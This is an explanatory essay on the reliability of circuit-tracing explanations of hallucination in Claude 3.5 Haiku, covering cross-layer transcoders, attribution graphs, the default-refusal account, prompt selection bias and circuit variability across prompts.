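# How far circuit-level explanations of hallucination can be trusted

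## The circuit account of hallucination and the tools behind it

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several kinds of error in language models. Here it means a confident answer to a factual question that is false or invented. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if it names a sport for an athlete who does not exist, but not if it replies that it can find no such athlete. A circuit-level explanation accounts for these errors by describing which signals inside the network were active on the question, and which other signals they strengthened or weakened on the way to the answer.

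In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a circuit-level explanation of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight chat model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Under this default-refusal account, the model declines to answer by default, but internal signals for familiar names switch the refusal off. A false answer can follow when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Much of the evidence comes from a simplified stand-in for the model, which the same team described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Trust in the account therefore depends a good deal on how that stand-in works.

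### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Most current chat models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, using weights that set how much each position draws from earlier ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, passing its vector through many simple nonlinear units called neurons.

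Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Leaving out a rescaling step known as normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name is in the middle of the prompt and the answer has to appear at the end. Some layers add information about Jordan at the position of the name, attention carries part of it to the last position, and later layers turn it into a high logit for "Basketball". Because the stream is a sum, one can ask how much each earlier contribution matters to a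 later step.

### Feature dictionaries

Most neurons are hard to use as the units of such an analysis because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so each concept is represented by a direction that spans many neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, and the methods described next can produce interpretable units even without superposition.

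Those methods learn a feature dictionary. A feature is a direction or unit that a trained auxiliary network finds, that is active on few inputs, and that often seems to stand for something a person can name. The simplest auxiliary network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes a vector of activations $h$ from one place in the model, computes a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from those. Training minimises

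$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes errors in the reconstruction, the second punishes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Labels come afterwards. A researcher, or another language model, looks at the passages of text on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common.

An SAE describes what a set of activations contains at one place. It does not describe how the network computed them. To follow an influence from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it, one would have to account for a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training a different object, the transcoder. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that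 layer's output through sparse features:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are learned matrices, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines its activation, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by that activation and adds to its output. The direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can study a feature without any prompt. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens would activate it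 most and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish and other European surnames.

A transcoder of this kind is per-layer: it writes to the layer it imitates and no other. The default-refusal account rests on a variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT, whose features can write to all later MLP layers too. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer $\ell$ have activations

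$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the layer's encoder matrix, and JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate of the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ sums contributions from that layer and every layer before it:

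$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors through which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$, so a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it reaches. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the sum of two losses,

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

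In the reconstruction loss, $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output and $L$ is the number of layers. In the sparsity penalty, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The hyperbolic tangent rises from zero and levels off at one, so for strongly active features the penalty is close to a count of those features. The constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off, and $\lambda$ again sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

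The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, averaging 235 active per token. The team trained it on a mixture of ordinary text and the kind of data used to turn a raw model into an assistant.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

The researchers use a trained CLT to build a replacement model. They run the original network, but at each MLP layer they compute the CLT's features from the layer's input and replace the layer's output with the sum of the contributions from those features and features in earlier layers. Attention works as before. The replacement model only loosely approximates the original, since small errors at one layer feed into the next. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time.

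For any single prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model, which changes the plain replacement model in two ways. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. These error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is little evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary of random features would match just as well, with the error terms supplying nearly all of the MLP output.

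What the freezing buys is linearity. With attention and normalisation fixed, and with the transcoder features standing in for the MLPs, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The influence of one feature on another becomes a number that one can calculate, and these numbers are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are of four kinds: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms, and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

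$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target. The matrix $J$ (the notation omits the two token positions) combines all the routes by which something written at layer $\ell$ can reach the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The formula carries what the source writes forward and measures how well it lines up with what the target responds to. The sum of all the edges entering a feature is its input before the threshold.

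Suppression in an attribution graph means only that one feature makes a negative contribution to another's input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for chat-formatted prompts contributes 3 to a refusal feature whose threshold is 1, so the refusal feature is on. If a feature for a familiar name, with activation 2 and a weight of −1.5 per unit, then contributes −3, the total falls to 0 and the refusal feature turns off.

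Graphs include only active features by default, so a fully suppressed refusal feature would not appear in them. Ameisen and colleagues use this case to illustrate the problem. They found the relevant features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person and looking at features active on at least one of the two. Anyone who adds an inactive feature to a graph must already suspect that it matters. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from the name to the end of the prompt but does not show why the attention heads moved it. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and researchers can neither interpret them nor trace them further back.

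A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their total direct and indirect influence on the output, and by default keeps those that account for roughly 80% of it. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then simplify the graph by hand, merging features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a supernode, which they treat as one step. In one of the team's examples, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The prompt called for an acronym, so only the word's initial D mattered, and the team merged the three features. The team also tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered their needs.

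The published diagrams, with a handful of labelled boxes and arrows, come from the end of this process. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, in ordinary language tasks, a label such as "unknown entity" likely lumps together features that do different jobs at different depths of the network.

### The default-refusal account in outline

Lindsey and colleagues observe that language models tend to guess because their first and longest phase of training rewards plausible continuations. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" plausibly continues with some sport, even though Batkin is an invented name. Without the chat format, Haiku completed it with "pickleball". Later training, known as finetuning, discourages such guesses when the model acts as an assistant. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku's response was an apology and a statement that it could find no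 definitive record of him. The researchers then looked for the circuit that produces this response.

In the team's graph for the Batkin question, two groups of features promote different first words for the reply. Features related to sports promote the name of a sport, while "can't answer" features promote the apology, which is what the model gives. The "can't answer" features receive input from features for unfamiliar names and from features that are active on chat-formatted prompts in general. The latter input is the reason for thinking that refusal is on by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These have negative edges to the "can't answer" features, which are weak or silent on this prompt, and the model answers "Basketball". "Refusal" here always means declining for lack of knowledge.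 Refusals of harmful requests involve other features.

In this account, hallucination occurs when this mechanism fails. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The proposed explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model had no reliable answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already used SAEs to find directions that separate known from unknown entities and affect whether a chat model refuses. The SAEs were trained on the model before chat finetuning, and Ferrando and colleagues suggested that finetuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues credit this work and present their own as corroborating it. They add the connections between features, showing which ones promote refusal and which suppress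 it.

### Five claims in one

The account consists of five claims that need different evidence, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject it as a whole.

*Recognition* is the claim that some features separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Correlation is enough to support it. The test requires activations on many names whose familiarity has been established independently of the features. Some of those names should be kept out of the search for features, because among millions of candidates a few will separate any small set of names by chance. Familiar and unfamiliar names also differ in other ways, such as how common their parts are, and a good test would hold these constant.

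The claim that refusal features are on by default in a chat prompt is hard to test, because the account predicts that they are off for most questions a chat model answers correctly. The claim is therefore about what would happen if nothing suppressed them. Measurements across many chat prompts help, especially prompts that name nobody. A better test is to remove recognition and check whether refusal returns.

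The word *suppression* implies that recognition turns the refusal features off, which is a causal claim. But the two groups of features could move in opposite directions because both respond to a third thing. A negative edge in a graph only suggests a causal link in the model. To confirm it, researchers have to raise or lower the recognition features in the original network and check whether the refusal features and the answer change. They also need a matched control, the same intervention on random or irrelevant features of equal number or size, because a large enough intervention in almost any direction may disturb a model's output.

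Artificial hallucinations are of limited use for testing *misfire*, the claim that natural hallucinations come from wrongful suppression. Forcing a model to invent a sport for Batkin shows that suppression can produce a false answer, but most false answers might still arise in some other way. A better test would compare a large collection of errors that a model made without intervention with its correct answers and correct refusals. If the claim holds, recognition features should be more active, and refusal features less active, on the errors than on refusals of comparable questions, and restoring the refusal features should stop many of the errors. It also matters what the recognition features respond to. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for the public, misfires can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about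 the person. The Karpathy case does not fit that description well, because the model lacked one particular fact, not all knowledge of him. Its false answer was a paper from his own field, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute the guess to the model's knowledge that he works on deep learning.

Finally, *generality* is the claim that all this holds across prompts and models. Establishing it requires repeating the experiments with other questions and other networks, and preferably with other feature dictionaries. The public summary describes refusal as the default behaviour "in Claude", although the paper claims only that the graph "suggests" this.

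Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A model might have recognition features that work very well but don't affect its refusals. Or the whole mechanism might exist but account for only a small share of the false answers that users see. This second possibility matters most to anyone hoping to reduce hallucination by acting on these features.

### Between the graph and the model

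The inference from a graph to a claim about how chat models work can fail at three points, even when the graph is carefully made.

The full graph describes the replacement model nearly by definition, because its edges are calculated from that model's weights and activations. The published diagram is less certain to do so, because it omits whatever was pruned or the researchers judged uninteresting, and somebody chose the labels on its boxes.

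A deeper problem is that the replacement model may not describe the original, since two networks can give the same outputs by different routes. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the internal steps also match, and they note that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might not have it. The cross-layer design can also hide steps that the original network takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it is misleading if the original network uses the longer chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) documents this type of failure in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the CLT rewrote multi-step circuits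 as sums of single steps.

Lindsey and colleagues write that one cannot use the graphs to draw conclusions "with certainty about the underlying model", because the graphs come from the replacement model. The team uses the graphs to form hypotheses, then tests them by intervening in Haiku itself. By their own standard, any part of the default-refusal account supported only by a graph is a conjecture.

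It remains unclear whether findings from one prompt apply to others. Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, and its frozen attention patterns and error terms are specific to that prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits found for one query from circuits derived from a set of examples of a task, and the graphs for Jordan and Batkin are the first kind. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the cases in the paper, which come from that quarter, "undoubtedly a biased sample".

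## What tracing a single prompt can show

The default-refusal account began with attribution graphs for a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues describe four in detail, two about sport and two about academic papers. In three, the model either answered correctly or declined to answer, and only the fourth is an example of the hallucination that the account is meant to explain.

### The four prompts

For the first prompt, the question about Michael Batkin, Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the first token of Haiku's apology. The "can't answer" features at the centre of the graph are typically active where an assistant disputes a question's premise or says it lacks the information to reply. They received input from features for the chat format and from "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names had activated the "unknown name" features.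 Any first name should activate the first-name feature, so the team suggests that names, too, count as unfamiliar by default.

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were all either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and the team found that they received negative input from the "known entity" and "known answer" features. Two paths led to the answer "Basketball", one from Jordan to basketball and another from the word "sport" to the names of sports. The second path doesn't require knowing who the person is, so the model could guess a sport for Batkin too.

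The third prompt asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study. The model replied that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The "can't answer" features were active again, with input from chat features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active.

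When Andrej Karpathy's name replaced Batson's in the prompt, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, though more weakly, and had negative edges to the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.

This record gives some support to the idea that the "known answer" features reflect recognition of a name. The team identified these features on a question about an athlete, and several of them also appeared for a famous researcher but not for a less famous one. The recognition account predicts this difference, but the test is small, since four names can differ in many ways besides familiarity.

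The claim that refusal is the default rests on the positive input from chat features on the Batkin and Batson prompts. How well that input supports the claim depends on the route it takes. Ameisen and colleagues explain that part of an edge runs straight along the residual stream, and its strength per unit of activation is the same on every prompt. Another part runs through attention heads and changes with the prompt. If the first part dominates, chat features push towards refusal in every chat, and two prompts are decent evidence of that push. The paper's argument does not separate the two parts. A constant push would still not establish the default, because other inputs might usually outweigh it even when no familiar name is present.

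The misfire explanation rests on the Karpathy prompt alone. Even if the graph is right in every detail, none of the four prompts provides a comparison by asking for a paper by a researcher whose work the model can name correctly. If the "known answer" features are just as weak for such a researcher, their activity does not distinguish errors from correct answers. Alternatively, the model might have stored a false association between Karpathy and the ImageNet paper, in which case the refusal mechanism worked as it should and the memory was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues instead interpret the title as a plausible guess by a model that had already committed to answering. As support, they show that inhibiting the "known answer" features eventually produced a refusal, but a refusal after strong inhibition is compatible with both explanations.

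### Features that are silent

The account explains both "Basketball" and the false paper by the absence of a refusal. A standard graph omits inactive features, and pruning would remove them anyway, because a feature with zero activation has no effect on anything later in the model. Someone who traced only the word "Basketball" would find the paths from Jordan and from "sport", and might reasonably conclude that refusal features played no part in the answer.

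Ameisen and colleagues used contrastive pairs to look for features that were suppressed on a prompt. A researcher chooses two prompts, $p$ and $q$, that differ in the way being studied, and lists the features active on each, $A(p)$ and $A(q)$. Features in $A(q)$ but not in $A(p)$ are candidates for suppression on $p$. The researcher can then add them to the graph for $p$ and calculate their inputs, including the negative ones. With the Jordan prompt as $p$ and the Batkin prompt as $q$, the candidates included "can't answer" features.

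Comparing two prompts can't reveal a feature that is inactive on both, so the choice of pair limits what the researcher can find. Jordan and Batkin differ in fame, but Batkin also does not exist, his surname is much rarer, and the two replies begin with different words. A feature that is active only for Batkin could be responding to any of these differences. If the researcher instead kept Jordan in both prompts and changed the question from the sport he plays to what he ate on a particular day, the candidates would be features for a missing fact about a familiar person, which is the situation in the Karpathy prompt. If Haiku has separate features for that, the Jordan–Batkin pair could easily have missed them, and the researcher would wrongly attribute a failure elsewhere in the model to name recognition.

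Work with other methods suggests that this worry is warranted. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits made of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. They scored each connection by how much the output changes when its activation is replaced with the one from an altered prompt. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, they altered prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the set of important connections changed with the amount of noise. They conclude that such findings depend on the exact comparison a researcher makes.

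Ameisen and colleagues would like a search that does not require a pair of prompts. One of their ideas is to ablate active features and record which inactive ones turn on. This might have found the "can't answer" features from the Jordan prompt alone. But if either of two active features is enough to keep a third off, the search would miss the third unless the researcher ablated both at once.

Looking at connections across many prompts does not solve the problem either. The fixed, residual-stream part of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has a weight $V_{st}$, but with millions of features most such weights are interference between features that never occur together. To filter these out, the team multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

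$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose a "known entity" feature always turns off a refusal feature. The product $a_t a_s$ is then zero on every prompt, and so is the score, however negative $V_{st}$ is. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the more this filter hides the connection. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly.

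### Grouping features by hand and by machine

"Can't answer" and "known entity" are supernodes, groups of features that researchers assembled by hand. Some grouping is hard to avoid because individual features tend to be narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Similarly, refusals on different prompts may involve different "can't answer" features, and a researcher who searched other prompts for only the features found on the Batkin prompt would underestimate how general the mechanism is.

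Grouping features leaves a lot to judgement. The team sometimes merged features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar effects on the output or similar connections, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". One group for Michael Jordan, in a graph from their small 18-layer model, included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. That may be harmless, since the feature did respond to Jordan on that prompt, but a group is weaker evidence for a claim if it was built to illustrate that claim.

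Feature labels can also be wrong. In arithmetic, the team could check each feature against the full range of two-digit additions, and found that labels based on text samples alone were often wrong. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for refusal features, which have many gradations. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model cannot answer, so researchers can't do an equivalent check of whether a "can't answer" feature represents missing knowledge or, say, an apologetic tone.

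Lindsey and colleagues took the precaution of fixing labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This stops a researcher from moving a feature to another group because an experiment came out badly, but the hypothesis could still influence the original grouping. The paper mentions neither preregistration (publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data) nor blinding, which here would mean having people who did not know the hypothesis do the labelling.

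Since then, several groups have tried to automate this step. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that, because earlier grouping was manual, nobody had defined what makes a supernode good. They propose that its members should play similar roles, that no one group should dominate, and that features with opposite effects on the output should be in separate groups. Their program describes each unit by how much each input token contributes to it and how much it contributes to each likely output, then clusters units with similar profiles. A person still chooses the number of clusters. They tested the program on individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not on transcoder features.

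Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, in which a language model sorts written descriptions of the features into groups. This costs about five to sixty cents per graph, whereas a researcher needs one to two hours to do the same work. In tests run by another language model on 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were at least as easy to interpret as the human ones. But on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established. Neither these tests nor the criteria in *ADAG* can show whether a group is one step in the original network, because features that do different jobs can fit the same coherent description.

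*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows that very different groupings of features can pass the same test. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", run on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, human annotators had put 21 features into five groups. Birardi and Paulo's program put 458 features into eight, by checking how each feature responded to a few related prompts. They then amplified the groups from the Dallas prompt on prompts about the other 49 states, trying to change the answer to Austin. The automatic groups worked for 40 of the 49 states and the human ones for 38, while equal numbers of random features never worked. Both sets of groups clearly contain features that affect the answer, but the test hardly distinguishes them, even though one set is more than twenty times the size of the other. By analogy, a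 successful intervention on a "can't answer" group would show that the group contains features that affect refusal, but not whether the researchers drew its boundary in the right place.

### How the choice of prompts limits the conclusion

The published cases come from the roughly one prompt in four that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight. The team picked prompts that it hoped would be interesting, then concentrated on those whose graphs it could make sense of. The second selection is the bigger problem for a theory of hallucination, because a graph is probably easier to make sense of when the mechanism is simple. If the success rate for hallucinations were also a quarter, and every readable graph fitted the account, the account could still explain anywhere between 25% and 100% of hallucinations.

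Automation makes even stricter selection easy. In a trial of open-ended exploration, Patel and colleagues generated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had a language model rate how interesting they were. They reviewed the top ten by hand and found two worth presenting. This is a sensible way to look for new phenomena, but the two graphs provide almost no information about the other 998.

It helps to ask how much a few prompts could establish under ideal conditions. Suppose that researchers draw $n$ prompts at random from some population of hallucinations, and that the account fits all of them. If it fails on a fraction $f$ of the population, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

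$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The misfire claim rests on a single traced prompt, which puts the upper bound on the account's failure rate at 95%. Three successes out of three would lower the bound to 63%, so the account could still fail more often than it works. Ten out of ten would lower it to 26%, and a hundred out of a hundred to 3%.

Even these bounds are not justified when researchers choose the prompts. The formula assumes that prompts are sampled without regard to whether the account fits them. Researchers who keep looking for a prompt that fits will nearly always find one. An account that fails on 90% of prompts would still fit at least one of twenty random prompts with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Nothing suggests that the team searched this way for the Karpathy example, but the paper does not report how many hallucinations the team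 examined, so readers cannot estimate how often the account fails. The Batkin prompt can't test the hypothesis, because the hypothesis came from it.

Lindsey and colleagues defend case studies. They argue that interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts, and that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value, much as a microscope is judged by the discoveries it makes possible. They add that this kind of descriptive work preceded many conceptual advances in biology.

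This seems a sound defence of starting with cases. A random sample of hallucinations would have been of little use to someone who did not yet know what to measure. There is some evidence on whether findings from cases hold more widely. In another of the team's cases, the Dallas prompt, Haiku appeared to work out "Texas" before "Austin". Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of this pattern, half about US states and half about countries, and ran them on Gemma-2-2B. Their program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97, so this case held up very well, at least for questions built on one pattern. In another of the original cases, Haiku seemed to choose the rhyme word in a poem before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the rest or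 the dictionary had missed the features. Both cases look convincing as single graphs, so how convincing a graph looks is a poor guide to how often its mechanism operates.

The capitals result also bears on the misfire claim, because the intermediate group appeared and affected the answer both when the model was wrong and when it was right. A step can be real and present during an error without causing it.

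Larger samples were feasible in 2025. To study refusals of harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues generated graphs for 200 prompts from an existing dataset and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Their section on hallucination describes no comparable set of questions about obscure people or missing facts.

### Execution traces and the spread across prompts

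In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" and contrast them with general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$ for any two numbers. In software, an execution trace lists the instructions that a program carried out on one input. If the program contains the rule "if the name is familiar, answer; otherwise refuse", a trace of one run shows only the branch that was followed. Tracing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin shows both branches, but not the condition that selects between them, which might be familiarity, being a famous athlete, or having a surname that is common in the training data. Finding the condition requires varying the input and seeing where the behaviour switches. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues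 suggest merging graphs from many prompts, and note that earlier discoveries about how models add came from studying many related prompts together.

Merging would be straightforward if different prompts gave much the same circuit. Most of the research on this concerns simple tasks in small models, and much of it traces whole attention heads and MLPs, so it is only indirect evidence about the generality claim. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. They measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that recur in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% for individual neurons. The average was 17.3% for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, which are closer to the units in the hallucination graphs.

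One task suggests why. The model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met before Tom gave the key to" and has to supply "Anna". Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that at least half of the examples shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed the most important tenth of features for each example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Refusal could work similarly, with features for the chat format recurring across prompts while those that determine whether the model answers might not. Jordan's "known answer" features did reappear on the Karpathy prompt, which is some evidence against this, but they were weak there.

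The circuit a model uses can depend on a prompt's wording as well as its content. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. Circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct clusters of circuits for the name task above. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on lower-level details of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. It is therefore risky to assume that a model goes through the same steps for "Which sport does X play? Answer in one word" as for a casual question about the same person.

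The number of circuits also depends on the similarity threshold used to group them. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), arithmetic problems fell into about five families of circuits under one threshold and a single family under a looser one.

Some of the spread comes from the tools. Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of the same data and found that two circuits shared, on average, 56% of their combined connections. Wu and colleagues reduced this kind of variation with a better scoring rule. But when Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual approximations, the standard deviation across prompts for the same task was often close to half the mean. Better tools would not remove this variation, so even a perfect measurement on one prompt may show a connection as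 a good deal stronger or weaker than it typically is. Paraphrasing changed the circuits less in Méloux and colleagues' study than in Wu and colleagues', with an average overlap of 80%, probably because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences, which is the level at which the hallucination graphs operate.

Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires only copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but connections found only for one kind of token also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections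 shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and their tests distinguished the rules. They did not test for differences at the level of individual features.

Their result matters for Jordan and Batkin because the two names also differ in how common their tokens are. That difference alone could produce some of the contrast between the graphs, with no change in how the model decides whether to answer. Researchers can check this with a transfer test, which looks at whether features found on one prompt have the same effect on another. Lindsey and colleagues tested the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt on each of the other three prompts. On the question about Batson, for instance, activating them made the model invent a paper.

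## How closely the replacement model matches the original

Some of the five claims depend more than others on how closely the replacement model matches the original. The recognition claim barely depends on it, because it requires only the activations of features on different names, which researchers calculate from the original model's own residual stream. The default and suppression claims depend on it much more, because they concern how one feature affects another. Ameisen and colleagues measured the match in several ways, mostly on a small 18-layer research model rather than on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

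### Matching outputs

The simplest test is to run the replacement model without error terms and see whether it predicts the same next token as the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model built from it matched the original on 50% of prompts. Smaller dictionaries and per-layer transcoders matched less often.

The prompts were short pieces of ordinary text, such as a patent description cut off after "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, on which almost any approximation would succeed, so the match on unfiltered text is probably higher than 50%. But keeping only correct predictions also excludes all the original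 model's errors, including hallucinations. The 18-layer model also had no chat training, so the test couldn't show whether a replacement model reproduces refusals.

This test is strict because errors build up from layer to layer, and a single one can spoil the prediction. But a replacement model would still pass if it reached the right token through a different computation from the original's.

Ameisen and colleagues report that the dictionary rebuilds Haiku's MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, against about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. These figures can't be converted into match rates, because some reconstruction errors have no effect on the output. But they do give some reason to worry that Haiku's replacement model is the less accurate of the two.

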